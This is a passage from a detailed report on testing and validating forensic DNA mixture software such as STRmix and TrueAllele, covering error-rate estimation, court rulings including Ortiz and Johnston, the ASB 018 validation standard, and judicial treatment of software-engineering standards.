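A tester can draw on samples that don't exactly match the case, which statisticians call borrowing strength. In the previous section's hypothetical sweep, the program wrongly excluded two of 60 contributors (3 percent) at 125 picograms and nine of 60 (15 percent) at 62. A case with 90 picograms falls between these steps, so a tester could fit a curve through the whole sweep to estimate the error rate at that amount, with a margin of error.

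The same idea allows a compromise between using only the 12 close matches and using the looser set of 40. As a rough illustration, a tester might count each of the 28 looser matches as half a test. The 12 tests would become the equivalent of 26, and the upper bound would fall from 22 percent to about 11. But someone has to justify that weight. A statistical model can estimate the weights from the data if the data contains enough errors to show how performance changes.

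Borrowing results from similar conditions also relies on errors changing gradually as conditions change. New York's FST began dropping loci abruptly at its 97 percent cutoff, so tests just below the cutoff would have been a poor guide to its behaviour just above it. It's also much safer to estimate between tested conditions than beyond them. Results from mixtures of two, three and four people may suggest what will happen with five, but there are no results from larger mixtures to constrain the estimate.

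### Making new samples to match the case

When there isn't enough existing data, a laboratory can make more by mixing DNA from volunteers in the amounts and proportions that the case suggests, then processing it with the same kit, instrument and settings. Because the laboratory knows who contributed, it can count false inclusions and exclusions. If it made 59 mixtures and saw no errors, the upper bound on the error rate would be about 5 percent. That is much lower than 22 percent, but 59 mixtures is a lot of work for one case.

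Nobody knows for certain what the crime sample contains. The analyst sees a chart and infers that there were, say, three contributors in a ratio of 5:2:1. If the laboratory makes only samples like that, it relies on an inference that may be wrong. A better plan is to make three-person and four-person mixtures, keep the ones whose charts resemble the chart in the case, and see how often analysts count the contributors correctly without being told which mixtures are which.

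Laboratories could share much of this work. Abebe and colleagues want researchers to build testing tools with large databases of samples, so that a defence lawyer could enter the features of a case and see how the program performs on similar ones. A laboratory would then need to make new samples only for unusual cases.

### Rerunning the case under other assumptions

Without collecting new samples, an analyst can also rerun the evidence from the case under other assumptions that an expert could reasonably defend, and report how much the likelihood ratio changes. In 2017, NIST statisticians Steven Lund and Hari Iyer proposed a general version of this idea that arranges possible assumptions in a "lattice", from weak ones that most experts would accept to strong ones that only some would. Weak assumptions allow a wide range of likelihood ratios, and the range narrows as the assumptions get stronger.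 Lund and Iyer call the result an "uncertainty pyramid", and they demonstrated it on glass fragments and fingerprint comparison scores.

For a DNA mixture, an analyst might do 12 runs, covering every combination of three peak thresholds (30, 40 and 50 units), two numbers of contributors (three and four) and two values of the correction for shared ancestry. If all 12 give ratios above a million, the disputed settings probably don't matter. If some favour inclusion and others exclusion, as the two sides' analyses did in the Hillary case, the court should hear which assumption causes the difference.

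The ranges can be very wide. Gill and colleagues describe an exercise in which laboratories analysed the same mixture with LRmix and reported ratios from 2,600 to 320 trillion. They attribute most of the spread to analysts' choices, such as the assumed chance that an allele fails to appear on the chart, and note that many of these choices were meant to be conservative. In the STRmix exercise where nine participants wrongly excluded a true contributor, the other responses ranged from about 20,000 to 4 million. Most of that variation came from settings in the software that reads the peaks.

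Whether such a range matters depends on the other evidence. If the suspect and 10,000 other people were equally likely to have left the DNA based on that evidence, a ratio of 20,000 gives odds of 2 to 1 that the suspect did, or a probability of about 67 percent. A ratio of 4 million gives about 99.7 percent. If the other evidence already put the probability at 50 percent, both ratios would give more than 99.99 percent, and the jury could ignore the difference.

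Lund and Iyer also raise a more philosophical objection to the way experts present likelihood ratios. In the theory that justifies these ratios, people use their own probabilities to make their own decisions. The theory does not imply that a juror should adopt an expert's ratio, so Lund and Iyer argue that the expert has to show how uncertain the ratio is.

A group of forensic statisticians, including STRmix's John Buckleton, replied in 2018 that Lund and Iyer were attacking a practice nobody defends. They wrote that everyone agrees a court shouldn't accept an expert's number without examining it, and that courts often do examine the basis for such numbers. They still consider the likelihood ratio the best summary of the evidence, as long as the expert explains how it was calculated. Others have objected to putting any range around the ratio, because the ratio already expresses the expert's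 uncertainty.

The reply fairly describes good practice, but cross-examination can only explore alternatives that somebody has calculated. A juror who finds a threshold of 30 more convincing than one of 50 can't work out the new ratio in the jury room. The objection to ranges is reasonable if the expert has averaged over all the plausible settings, but many programs take the threshold and the number of contributors as fixed inputs, so their results don't include the uncertainty about either.

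What to do with conflicting runs is a separate dispute. Gill and colleagues discuss a proposal by Alladio and others for comparing different programs. If all the programs give ratios on the same side of 1, the expert reports the one most favourable to the defendant, and otherwise calls the result inconclusive. This rule would have made the DNA evidence against Hillary inconclusive. In one NIST exercise it would also have prevented a false inclusion, since EuroForMix gave a non-contributor a ratio between about 1,000 and a million, while STRmix gave about zero. (The exercise's organisers had built that person's profile from alleles in the mixture, so an analyst would rarely see anything like it in casework.)

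Critics of the rule answer that a ratio of 1 isn't special. If the odds against a suspect start at a million to one, ratios of 10 and 1,000 both leave the suspect an unlikely source, and a disagreement over whether the ratio is above or below 1 matters no more than a disagreement between those two values. They add that averaging the results might be better than reporting the lowest. Gill and colleagues think finding out why programs disagree matters most, and regret that the field has put so little effort into it.

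Rerunning a case can't show that any of the answers is right, because the crime sample has no known ground truth. Twelve runs may agree closely and all be wrong if they all assume that the contributors are unrelated. Rerunning is also open to the same gamesmanship as robust adversarial testing, since each side will have its own view of which assumptions are defensible.

### Five contributors or six: *United States v. Ortiz*

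Judges can connect a test to a case more simply by asking whether the sample falls within the range that the laboratory's own tests validated. Jin and colleagues cite two recent federal cases in which judges excluded STRmix results because the samples fell outside that range.

In January 2020, San Diego police found a handgun in a car with four people in it, including Francisco Ortiz. The city's crime laboratory swabbed the gun and found a complex mixture of DNA. Its analyst, Adam Dutra, judged that five people had contributed, and STRmix gave a likelihood ratio of 542 million in favour of Ortiz being one of them. The laboratory had validated STRmix for up to five contributors, one more than most laboratories, and its policy was not to analyse mixtures of six or more. The admissibility of the result therefore depended on whether Dutra had counted correctly.

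Dan Krane, the defence expert, testified that the chart showed 12 peaks at several loci, which would mean at least six people if all 12 were real. Dutra considered two of the 12 to be artefacts but said he could not rule out a six-person mixture.

Judge Gonzalo Curiel looked at how accurately analysts in general count the people in a DNA mixture. In the study of 31 laboratories, analysts got the number wrong for 64 percent of five-person mixtures and for every six-person one. Their wrong counts for these mixtures were always too low. In the San Diego laboratory's own validation, the analyst miscounted 45 percent of the five-person mixtures. In a simulation of tens of billions of mixtures, 86 percent of those with six people looked as if they had five or fewer, because people share alleles.

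The facts of the case made an undercount even more likely. Two of the people in the car were a mother and daughter, who must share at least one allele at every locus, and nobody had told Dutra about them. The sample contained 450 picograms of DNA, less than the recommended 500, and each of several runs through the instrument used up about 15 percent of what was there. Some alleles may therefore have been missing from the chart Dutra used for his count. Curiel found a "significant likelihood" of six or more contributors.

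Prosecutors also argued that even if Dutra had undercounted the contributors, the mistake would tend to favour Ortiz, and any false inclusions would have low ratios. The highest ratio the laboratory had seen for a false inclusion after undercounting a five-person mixture was 539, and Ortiz's ratio was about a million times larger.

Curiel declined to extrapolate because none of the studies prosecutors cited had set out to test this for six-person mixtures. The evidence from smaller mixtures was also inconsistent. In the 31-laboratory study, false inclusions in three- and four-person mixtures occurred only after analysts had overestimated the number of contributors, but the San Diego laboratory got several false inclusions after underestimating it. If the number made no difference, the laboratory would have had no reason to refuse six-person samples. Curiel excluded the result in June 2024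 and added that he would have excluded it anyway as unfairly prejudicial, since neither expert had allowed for the mother and daughter.

The ruling does not establish that the ratio was wrong. The prosecutors may have been right that an undercount was harmless, and they could have tested this. The laboratory's computers could not run STRmix with six contributors, but they could run a six-person mixture as if it had five. The laboratory could have made mixtures containing about 450 picograms of DNA from six known people, including a mother and daughter. Its analysts could then have estimated the number of contributors in the usual way and compared each mixture with the DNA of people who had not contributed. If no non-contributor had received a ratio near 542 million, the prosecutors' argument would have been much stronger.

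Orrick, another federal judge in California, had dealt with a similar dispute in *United States v. Williams* in 2019. The laboratory had validated a program called Bullet for mixtures of DNA from two to four people, but the mixture in that case may have come from five. Somebody did rerun the program assuming five, and FindLaw reports that the ratio fell substantially. Prosecutors in *Ortiz* relied instead on *United States v. Lewis*, but Curiel replied that the sample in that case had shown few specific signs of an undercount. Hall Approved's *United States v. Jazzmon Russell* records that a federal appeals court has since cited both *Williams* and *Ortiz* for the point that DNA evidence may be unreliable without proper validation.

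### Relatives in one household: *United States v. Johnston*

A sample can have an ordinary number of contributors and still lie outside the validated range. In *United States v. Johnston*, prosecutors in New York accused a man of sexually abusing a child in his household, and an army laboratory tested six stains from the family's comforter. Hausman, Pollock and colleagues (2025) describe the testing in *United States of America v. Tyler Scott Johnston*, a brief supporting the defendant, so their account is partisan. The laboratory judged that five of the stains contained DNA from three people and the sixth contained DNA from four.

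The analyst compared two hypotheses for each stain. In one, the DNA came from Johnston, his wife and the child. In the other, it came from his wife and two unknown people unrelated to the family. For the four-person stain, she added another unknown person to both hypotheses. STRmix gave ratios of at least a quintillion (10^18).

Six relatives had used the comforter, and four of them slept in the bed every night. The realistic alternative to the child's DNA was therefore DNA from a brother or sister. Siblings share many alleles, so a sibling could explain the same peaks far better than a stranger. In a textbook exercise by Bright and Coble, the ratio fell from the thousands to 8 when the alternative source was the suspect's brother.

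STRmix has a feature for comparing relatives, but the laboratory had not validated it, so could not use it. The laboratory's case manager had recognised the problem early and asked for DNA samples from all the children in the home, which would have let the analyst account for the children directly, but the laboratory never received the samples.

The judge excluded the results in March 2025. According to the defence lawyers' case summary, *United States v. Tyler Scott Johnston* (Hausman, Pollock and colleagues), the judge did so under the Daubert test because of the gaps in the laboratory's capability and the missing family samples. The judge also found the results unfairly prejudicial, and irrelevant because nobody disputed that the family's DNA was on its own comforter. The government appealed.

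Validating the feature for relatives could have produced a sounder ratio for whose DNA was in the stains, but it would not have settled the two sides' disagreement about how the DNA got there. Prosecutors argued that finding the child's DNA mixed with Johnston's in those stains made the alleged abuse more likely. Hausman and colleagues reply that everyday use of the bed could also have left it there, and that both of the government's DNA experts agreed the results could not show how or when it arrived.

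A much simpler test would have helped answer that question. The laboratory could have swabbed several unstained parts of the comforter and measured how much of each family member's DNA was there. Finding the child's DNA in the stains would mean little if it was all over the fabric, but the prosecutors' argument would be considerably stronger if it was almost entirely confined to the stains.

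## Do audits that comply with a standard find the failures that matter?

A judge who excludes a DNA result because the sample lies outside a laboratory's validated range trusts the laboratory to have found the right range. The US standard for this validation is ASB 018, the AAFS Standards Board's *Standard for Validation of Probabilistic Genotyping Systems* (2020). Jin and colleagues compared the standard with five public reports of internal validations of STRmix to see whether a laboratory could comply and still leave a program's limits unknown. All five validations could count as compliant, but no laboratory had used the errors it recorded to limit the kinds of sample its analysts could run.

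### What ASB 018 requires

The AAFS Standards Board uses "shall" for requirements that an auditor can check and "should" for advice. An internal validation "shall address" four properties:

- Sensitivity: how well the program supports the presence of people who did contribute.
- Specificity: how well it supports the absence of people who did not.
- Precision: how much the likelihood ratio varies when the laboratory runs the same data again.
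- Accuracy: whether the program gives the expected ratio for samples simple enough to calculate in another way.

ASB 018 requires the test samples to represent the range the laboratory intends to analyse, in number of contributors, mixture ratio and amount of DNA, and to include some in poor condition. The laboratory must also "consider" what happens when an analyst gets the number of contributors wrong. The standard defines validation partly as showing that a process meets "predetermined specifications", but no clause requires the laboratory to write any down. The standard sets no maximum error rate or minimum number of samples.

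### The easiest way to comply

Jin and colleagues turned most of the "shall" statements they considered relevant to internal validation into questions to ask of each of five reports. Where the wording was ambiguous, they chose the reading that was easiest to satisfy. One of them then searched more than 280 pages for a passage that answered each question. Two reports came from New York City's laboratory (2016 and 2021), and the others from the Colorado Bureau of Investigation (2018), the Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office (2019) and the Maryland State Police (2024).

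| Wording in ASB 018 | Reading that Jin and colleagues accepted | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| The laboratory "shall validate" the system | It had at least some part in running or reviewing the study | Colorado's report opens with a memo stating that ESR, which develops STRmix, submitted the summary and data |
| Studies "shall address" precision | Some part of the report deals with precision | Maryland tested precision on a single four-person mixture |
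| "Sufficient studies" to address variability | At least two samples, covering at least one source of variability | Maryland tested 17 five-person mixtures and New York (2021) tested 40, and neither explained why that was enough |
| Studies "shall also consider" a wrong number of contributors | Some part of the report considers the effect on some aspect of the system | Palm Beach and Maryland could comply by checking whether ratios rose or fell, without measuring error rates |
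| Evaluation based on the "intended application" | The report claims that the samples suit the intended use | No laboratory stated the range of samples it intended to analyse |

On this reading, a laboratory cannot violate some of the clauses. For example, ASB 018 forbids an internal validation from going beyond the conditions covered in developmental validation. But it defines developmental validation so broadly that the laboratory's own study could count as one, in which case any condition the study tested would already be covered.

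This method shows how little the standard demands. It doesn't show what an accreditation assessor would accept, and Jin and colleagues say so.

### What was missing at each stage

Jin and colleagues use a framework from earlier research to divide an audit into five stages: choosing what to test, setting expectations, measuring performance, judging the results and reporting them.

The most serious gap in the laboratories' tests was that some left out the analyst's estimate of the number of contributors. Palm Beach and Maryland gave STRmix the true number when they measured sensitivity and specificity, but no analyst knows that number in a real case. New York and Colorado used estimates. In New York's 2021 study, analysts underestimated the number of contributors in 25 of 40 five-person samples (63 percent), close to the 64 percent error rate in the 31-laboratory study cited in *Ortiz*. Several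 of New York's false exclusions occurred in mixtures that the analysts had undercounted. Laboratories also chose some test samples for convenience. Colorado and Maryland made mixtures from relatives' DNA, but the other three reports mention only varying amounts of allele sharing, which almost any set of mixtures would have.

The laboratories rarely said in advance what performance they would accept, so it is hard to see what result they would have counted as a failure. Maryland found false inclusion rates of up to 1.3 percent and false exclusion rates of up to 16 percent, and concluded that STRmix had performed "as expected". Other reports use words such as "high", "close" and "intuitive".

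Maryland's phrase is defensible, because even a sound program produces some false inclusions, so a rate of 1.3 percent does not by itself indicate a fault. But the laboratory could have written down a test beforehand, such as the 1-in-x rule for non-contributors.

The laboratories often left out the harder samples when they measured performance. All five tested accuracy only on DNA from one person, although ASB 018 also allows simple two-person mixtures. In 2016 New York artificially degraded a single one-person sample and looked only at the ratio for the true contributor, so the experiment could not reveal a false inclusion. Palm Beach did not measure the new version's precision and relied instead on its validation of an older version and on its other experiments.

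The number of samples matters too. If a program made no errors on Maryland's 17 five-person mixtures, the 95 percent upper bound on its error rate would still be 16 percent. For New York's 40, it would be 7 percent.

Laboratories tended to explain away errors when they judged the results. New York's 2016 report describes its false inclusions as "not a failure of STRmix". In 2021 the laboratory argued that a trained analyst would notice certain wrong results and rerun the program correctly. The laboratory did not test this claim, and its analysts had just miscounted the contributors to most of the five-person mixtures. Colorado advised its analysts to "exhibit caution" in situations like the one that had produced several false exclusions.

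Some laboratories set a range of ratios that they treat as uninformative. In New York's 2021 report, the range is 0.001 to 1,000, and the laboratory would call any result within it inconclusive. This removes many weak false inclusions, but it would not have removed the ratio of about 4 million that Idaho's laboratory got for a non-contributor.

Finally, outsiders could not check much of the work. The reports describe test mixtures as "varying" in their proportions, often without giving the range. New York's 2016 report states that non-contributors got very low or zero ratios, but its graphs show several above 1, and it does not list the exact values.

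### Why the drafters left the wording loose

The AAFS Standards Board's published replies to comments on the drafts show that much of the standard's looseness was deliberate. One commenter warned that laboratories could satisfy the standard with "wholly inadequate" studies. The board replied that the comment was not actionable because it gave no specifics.

Other commenters made specific requests for a minimum number of samples, tests that assume one or two contributors too many, and tests on mixtures of relatives. The board answered that no single minimum would work because laboratories use different DNA tests and settings and analyse different samples. A laboratory might test only a few four-person mixtures to decide that it will not interpret them, while one that plans to interpret them needs a large set. The board thought further detail on the number of contributors would be "overly proscriptive",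 presumably meaning prescriptive, but it did add a clause on over- and underestimating that number.

In a second round of comments, someone pointed out that this clause said only that laboratories "should" consider the effect. The AAFS Standards Board changed the word to "shall". That made the clause mandatory, but it still requires laboratories only to "consider" the effect, so an auditor has almost nothing to check.

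Some requirements also became weaker during drafting. OSAC's *Validation Standards for Probabilistic Genotyping Systems* (2016), the draft from which ASB 018 developed, used precision studies as the basis for setting an "acceptable amount of variation" in the results. The published standard requires only that these studies show the range of values. A commenter had asked the board to restore the missing words. The board marked the comment as accepted but restored only the part about the range.

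The board also marked as accepted a proposal to count a developer's validation only if a laboratory independent of both the developer and the buyer did one too. The published clause still lets the developer do the developmental validation alone, and the replies give no reason for this.

### How far five reports can support the conclusion

Jin and colleagues estimate from the number of US laboratories using STRmix that about 100 validation reports should exist. They found five in the public repository, all on STRmix. Three predate ASB 018, and only Maryland claims that its report complies with it. The sample is therefore weak evidence of how common these gaps are, but much better evidence that the standard permits them, because one compliant report with a serious gap would show that.

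The reports are very similar, which Jin and colleagues attribute to a reporting template from STRmix's developers and to shared guidelines from SWGDAM, the FBI-sponsored working group. Other laboratories that use the same template may well have similar gaps.

Two of the five authors, Dan Krane and Nathaniel Adams, frequently testify as expert witnesses in cases involving this kind of software. Krane was the defence expert in *Ortiz*, and Adams found the undisclosed function in New York's FST. Jin and colleagues disclose the two experts' roles and say that their experience directed the study towards practices they saw as risky for defendants. Readers therefore have reason to check the examples, and they can because the team lists the pages it relied on.

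The team also had to infer the standard's purpose, since the board does not state its goals explicitly. The idea that validation should set limits on the samples a laboratory analyses comes partly from AAFS's *Factsheet for ANSI/ASB Standard 018*, where AAFS warns that its factsheets are not meant to interpret any part of a standard.

A laboratory may also have limits that don't appear in its validation report. ASB 018 requires it to derive its interpretation protocols, the rules its analysts follow in casework, from internal validation. Jin and colleagues' list of requirements omits this clause. When a commenter asked for guidance on samples outside the tested range, the board replied that such guidance belonged in an interpretation protocol. The AAFS Standards Board's *ANSI/ASB Standard 020* (2018) also requires laboratories to verify that their mixture protocols produce reliable and consistent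 conclusions. San Diego's laboratory, for example, had a policy against analysing mixtures of six or more people.

The finding that no laboratory set such limits should therefore be read as being about the reports. Outsiders such as defence experts still cannot tell whether a laboratory put the limit in the right place if the limit is in one document and the errors are in another, or are not public.

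Laboratories do not always choose the easiest reading of a standard. The Texas Forensic Science Commission's *OSAC Registry Standard Details* records that state police laboratories in Texas adopted only part of ASB 018 in October 2023. They did not adopt the provisions on documentation and conformance until May 2025. Jin and colleagues had counted any laboratory that had written a report as meeting the basic documentation requirement.

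### What SWGDAM and the UK regulator ask for

Many laboratories follow SWGDAM's *Guidelines for the Validation of Probabilistic Genotyping Systems* (2015), which are more detailed than ASB 018 but leave laboratories at least as much freedom. The guidelines advise testing with both correct and incorrect numbers of contributors, and with degraded DNA and shared alleles. The laboratory decides how many samples it needs and "may determine that a study is not necessary".

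A draft replacement, SWGDAM's *Internal Validation of Fully Continuous Probabilistic Genotyping Systems Module*, includes a worked example for a laboratory that plans to interpret mixtures of up to four people. The laboratory prepares 90 test samples from four-person mixtures and 32 from five-person mixtures, which exceed its intended limit. Another 180 samples contain DNA from parents and their children. Analysts run each profile with the number of contributors it appears to have, then with one more and one fewer. They also compare each profile with 10,000 simulated non-contributors.

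A laboratory that did all this would learn far more than most of the five reports reveal. But SWGDAM stresses that the example does not dictate types or numbers of samples. The main text says a laboratory should test the true number of contributors, vary the number "and/or" use the apparent number, so a laboratory could follow it and still leave out its analysts' mistakes. Perlin (2025), in *Comment on Proposed SWGDAM 2025 Guidelines for Internal PGS Validation*, also objected that the draft centres on issues in validating STRmix. Perlin developed TrueAllele and has a commercial interest, but the complaint is reasonable because the guidance is meant for every program of this type. In 2026, SWGDAM still listed the 2015 guidelines on its website.

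In the draft, SWGDAM also defends some of the language that Jin and colleagues criticise. It argues that any method becomes less certain when a contributor has left very little DNA, and that this "should not be viewed as a failure" of the software. That is right when the ratio drifts towards 1, since a program that still gave strong results with hardly any data would be worse. The argument is less convincing when the program firmly excludes a true contributor. An error affects a defendant in the same way whether the sample or the software caused it. If errors are common in faint four-person mixtures, the laboratory has a reason to stop analysing them even if the program is working perfectly.

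Britain's Forensic Science Regulator addresses the missing expectations better. Its *Software validation for DNA mixture interpretation* sets out validation as a sequence of 11 steps. The laboratory establishes what its users need, assesses the risks and sets acceptance criteria before it writes a plan and runs the tests. It then assesses the results against the criteria. A laboratory that followed this order could not call a false exclusion rate of 16 percent expected without showing that it had decided beforehand to accept that rate. Users could then dispute that decision.

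Developers also document their own compliance. Cybergenetics' *TrueAllele Casework System* (2023) explains in nine pages, clause by clause, how TrueAllele meets ASB 018. This gives a buyer a convenient index to the evidence. But the developer chooses how to read each clause, and where a clause uses only the word "address", almost any study on the subject would satisfy it. A developer also cannot show how well a particular laboratory's analysts count contributors.

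### New York City's audits of hiring tools

A rule can specify a measurement exactly and still be hard to enforce. New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to get an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. The main measure is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the rate for the most selected group. If a tool advances 40 percent of men and 30 percent of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.30 / 0.40, or 0.75. Two auditors with the same data should get the same ratio, but they could interpret a requirement to "address specificity" differently.

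The law's weakness is that employers have wide discretion to decide whether it covers their software. An employer might reason that its recruiters make the real decisions and that the tool merely helps. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) checked 391 employers and found published audits from only 18, but because of this discretion it could not conclude that the other 373 had broken the law. The paper uses "null compliance" to describe this situation, in which the public cannot tell an employer that is ignoring the law from one that the law does not cover.

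Jin and colleagues cite research suggesting that an audit could meet the law's requirements without fully assessing a tool's bias. An impact ratio compares outcomes between groups, so a tool that picked applicants at random would score well. They also cite a study recommending clearer rules on who counts as an independent auditor.

Lam and colleagues, who had carried out audits under the law, argue that requirements should be "verifiable or observable conditions", so that an auditor can reach an unambiguous opinion on whether a system meets them. The conditions that determine whether the law covers a tool should also be verifiable. If an employer had to publish its reasons for deciding that a tool was exempt, outsiders would at least have those reasons to check.

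### Rewriting a clause so that someone can check it

Jin and colleagues recommend that standards specify who does each task, the minimum they must do, and any preliminary steps, such as writing down the range of samples a laboratory intends to analyse. They also want defence lawyers and independent scientists to help draft the rules, because laboratories tend to prefer flexibility.

ASB 018's clause on contributors requires laboratories only to "consider the effect" of estimating too many or too few. As an illustration, a checkable version might be:

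> Before testing, the laboratory shall publish the maximum number of contributors it intends to analyse and the highest failure rate it will accept. Its casework analysts shall estimate the number of contributors in known mixtures without being told the true numbers. Some of these mixtures shall have one contributor more than the published maximum. The laboratory shall analyse each mixture twice, once with the analyst's estimate and once with the true number, each time comparing it with the true contributors and 200 listed non-contributors. A mixture fails if a true contributor gets a likelihood ratio below 1 or a non-contributor gets one above a million. For each estimated number of contributors, the laboratory shall publish the failures and the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate. If the bound from the runs using analysts' estimates exceeds the published acceptable rate, the laboratory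 shall not analyse casework samples with that estimated number of contributors.

The results are grouped by the analysts' estimates of the number of contributors, because in casework the laboratory has only an estimate. A six-person mixture that looks like five would be grouped with the five-person mixtures, which is the situation the judge feared in *Ortiz*. The second run uses the true number and shows how many failures came from miscounting.

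The cutoff is set at a million so that a sound program will very rarely fail by chance. Each mixture has 200 non-contributors, and as many as one in 1,000 of them may have a ratio above 1,000, so with a cutoff of 1,000 a sound program could fail up to one mixture in five. The higher cutoff also excludes false inclusions with ratios in the thousands, so the laboratory should publish those separately.

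This version sets no minimum number of samples, so it respects the board's main objection. A laboratory that accepted a failure rate of 10 percent would need to test 29 mixtures with no failures, or 46 with one. Seventeen five-person mixtures, as in Maryland, would be too few even if all passed, and forty, as in New York, would be enough only if none failed. A laboratory that did not want to interpret four-person mixtures could test just five. Even with no failures, the upper bound on its failure rate would be about 45 percent, and the clause would keep it from analysing four-person mixtures in casework.

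The work would be expensive, particularly for a small laboratory, and the clause covers only one source of error. The 200 non-contributors would mostly be unrelated to the people in the mixtures, so siblings would need a separate test. The failure rate would also depend on how many of the test mixtures exceeded the laboratory's maximum, and nobody knows exactly how common such mixtures are in casework.

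A laboratory could still choose an accepted failure rate of 50 percent. An auditor would have to report that the laboratory complied, but anyone reading the report would see that rate. If that isn't enough protection, a regulator or standards body would have to set a maximum rate.

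## What do courts and lawmakers require, and what access do testers get?

A clause that an auditor can check still needs someone to enforce it. For forensic software in the United States, that is usually a judge, who can keep a result from the jury if the prosecution has not shown that it is reliable. Judges have sometimes excluded DNA results because the sample was outside what the laboratory had validated, as in *Ortiz* and *Johnston*. They have been much less willing to exclude a result on the grounds that no independent party had checked the software.

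### IEEE 1012 in court

The main case is *United States v. Lewis*, which a federal court in Minnesota decided in 2020. The defence challenged a STRmix result with three experts, including a software engineer and Mats Heimdahl, a computer scientist at the University of Minnesota. According to *When Disciplines Disagree* (Schwartz, 2024), Heimdahl pointed to four gaps in how the developers had built and tested the program. They had not done a hazard analysis to identify the parts that most needed scrutiny, and they had no formal specification for an outsider to check the program against. Their change records were not detailed enough to trace the program's behaviour to particular pieces of code, and no independent party had formally inspected the code.

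The prosecution called no witness with a computer science degree, but the judge admitted the STRmix result, relying on guidance from SWGDAM, Britain's Forensic Science Regulator and the International Society for Forensic Genetics. The judge accepted that STRmix did not comply with IEEE's standards but thought it came close enough.

Accepting thin records as "close enough" is reasonable because documentation can be more or less complete, but the same allowance is hard to justify for the missing inspection, since an independent party either inspected the code or did not.

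A New York court went further in *People v. Burrus* (2023), a murder case. Defence experts, including a computer science professor, testified that the DNA program had not been through independent verification and validation. The court accepted one of the program's creators, a prosecution witness whose degrees were in chemistry, as an expert on such programs, including their coding. It admitted the evidence because forensic standards "do not require probabilistic genotyping programs to meet the IEEE standard". Compliance with forensic standards also weighed in favour of admission in *United States v. Anderson*, a federal ruling from the same year.

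These rulings give forensic standards a great deal of influence, although ASB 018 sets no maximum error rate or minimum number of samples. The reasoning in *Burrus* is also partly circular. The defence complained that forensic standards leave out an important kind of check, and the court answered that the standards don't require it.

In *Defending IEEE Software Standards in Federal Criminal Court*, Canellas (2021) describes IEEE 1012 as "under attack" and urges scientists, engineers and IEEE to explain the standard to judges. Otherwise, he warns, courts will go on letting unreliable evidence deprive people of life and liberty. He has argued for the standard before, as a co-author of *Trustworthy Evidence for Trustworthy Technology*. The judge in *Lewis* declined to make IEEE 1012 a condition of admission but did not find fault with it as engineering, so "attack" seems too strong. The decision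 is arguably a correct reading of a voluntary standard whose own annex leaves the duty of independence to outside regulations, but it doesn't establish that anyone had tested STRmix well enough.

There is a good case for the forensic side because its standards address the most common problems in DNA analysis, such as faint samples and miscounted contributors, while IEEE 1012 is written for software of every kind. Running known mixtures also gives a laboratory an error rate, which hazard paperwork would not. Mark Perlin of Cybergenetics has called validation tests "how real scientists assess reliability", and a Pennsylvania appeals court agreed in 2012 that scientists can validate a program without seeing its source code.

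Much of this is compatible with what the software experts asked for. In *United States v. Ellis*, a federal case in Pennsylvania about TrueAllele, Nathaniel Adams and Jeanna Matthews told the court that software engineering and forensic science both want validated products but validate them "through different processes". They asked the court to consider software standards in addition to forensic ones.

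### Whose acceptance counts?

Under both Frye and Daubert, judges consider whether the relevant scientific community accepts a method. Schwartz, then a Stanford law student, argues that DNA software belongs to two communities and should need acceptance in both. Judges already do something similar with medicines, when they hear from doctors about how complicated the body is and how often a treatment fails. But they seldom hear from experts in how programs fail when the evidence comes from a program.

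Schwartz searched the legal database Westlaw in December 2023 and found 23 cases in which courts had evaluated DNA programs under Daubert. The courts consistently relied on validation studies and the soundness of the underlying science. The trial ruling on TrueAllele in *Wakefield* illustrates this, though it applied Frye. The judge considered peer review, validation studies, the scientific community, legal acceptance and expert testimony under separate headings. The peer-reviewed articles were validation studies, state bodies had approved the program because of validation studies, earlier rulings rested on similar evidence, and the testimony described conference talks about validation studies. A flaw shared by the studies would therefore have affected the evidence under nearly all five headings.

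Schwartz thinks software needs more than this because it is discontinuous. A bridge that holds ten tonnes will normally hold nine, but a program can switch to different code when an input crosses a threshold, as New York's FST did. DNA validation studies can also sample few people. Schwartz notes that the most recent TrueAllele studies drew their samples from 20, four and nine people. A laboratory that makes hundreds of mixtures from nine donors is still testing only nine people's genotypes.

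Judges would have trouble finding computer scientists' opinions of a particular DNA program in journals, because academic computer scientists mostly study methods for preventing and finding errors and rarely evaluate individual products. Schwartz therefore suggests that courts ask whether the developer used methods the field accepts, such as hazard analysis and built-in checks for impossible values. Checking this should also be quicker than reading every line of code.

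Schwartz is less reliable on the record of code review. He writes that a defendant's review of the STRmix code revealed a fault affecting 60 cases. That was the Queensland fault, and according to the developers, laboratory staff noticed it in ordinary use. Schwartz does mention in a footnote that the developers dispute the fault's significance. This doesn't defeat the argument for hearing from software experts, but the example is evidence that faults can be found without code review.

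### Four levels of access

What a tester can find depends on what the developer and the laboratory provide. Access comes in roughly four levels, and a tester may get any combination of them.

| Access | What a tester can do with it | What may stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Published studies | Judge the design and the reported error rates | Individual results, and samples the laboratory left out |
| A working copy of the program | Measure error rates and rerun the case with other settings | The reason for a wrong answer |
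| The source code | Compare the program with its published method and find undisclosed features | How often an error occurs |
| Test data and fault records | Recalculate the reported results and see what has already gone wrong | Faults that nobody recorded |

Defence lawyers have fought hardest over source code, perhaps because developers have guarded it most closely. A working copy of the software and the underlying test data would often be more useful, especially if the dispute is about a threshold or the number of contributors. Fault records are probably most useful to a tester with little time, since they show which inputs have caused trouble before. Testers should get all of this for the version that produced the result in the case, because a clean review of a later version doesn't show that the earlier one worked correctly.

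Courts in several states first considered whether to order disclosure of a device's code in cases about breath tests for drink-driving. New York courts refused because defendants had "other avenues of challenge", such as the device's calibration records and the operator's checklist. New Jersey's experience with the Alcotest suggests that these records are a weak substitute for the code. *Seeking the Source*, by Bellovin, Blaze and colleagues, describes what emerged in *State v. Chun* (2008) after the defendants obtained the code.

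The Alcotest measures each breath twice, with an infrared sensor and an electrochemical one, so two breaths give four readings. If the readings from the two breaths differ too much, the operator asks for a third breath, and the device should use all six readings. Because of a programming error that overwrote stored data, the device could leave out a low electrochemical reading from the second breath. That reading would have favoured the driver. As many as 5 percent of defendants might need a third breath. A calibration check with a steady sample would produce readings that agree, so it would probably never run the faulty code.

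The reviewers also objected to the way the device averaged a series of readings. It averaged the first two, averaged the result with the third, then averaged that with the fourth, and so on. Bellovin and colleagues write that this gives the first reading the most weight, but the arithmetic gives the opposite. With four readings r1 to r4, the result is:

r1/8 + r2/8 + r3/4 + r4/2

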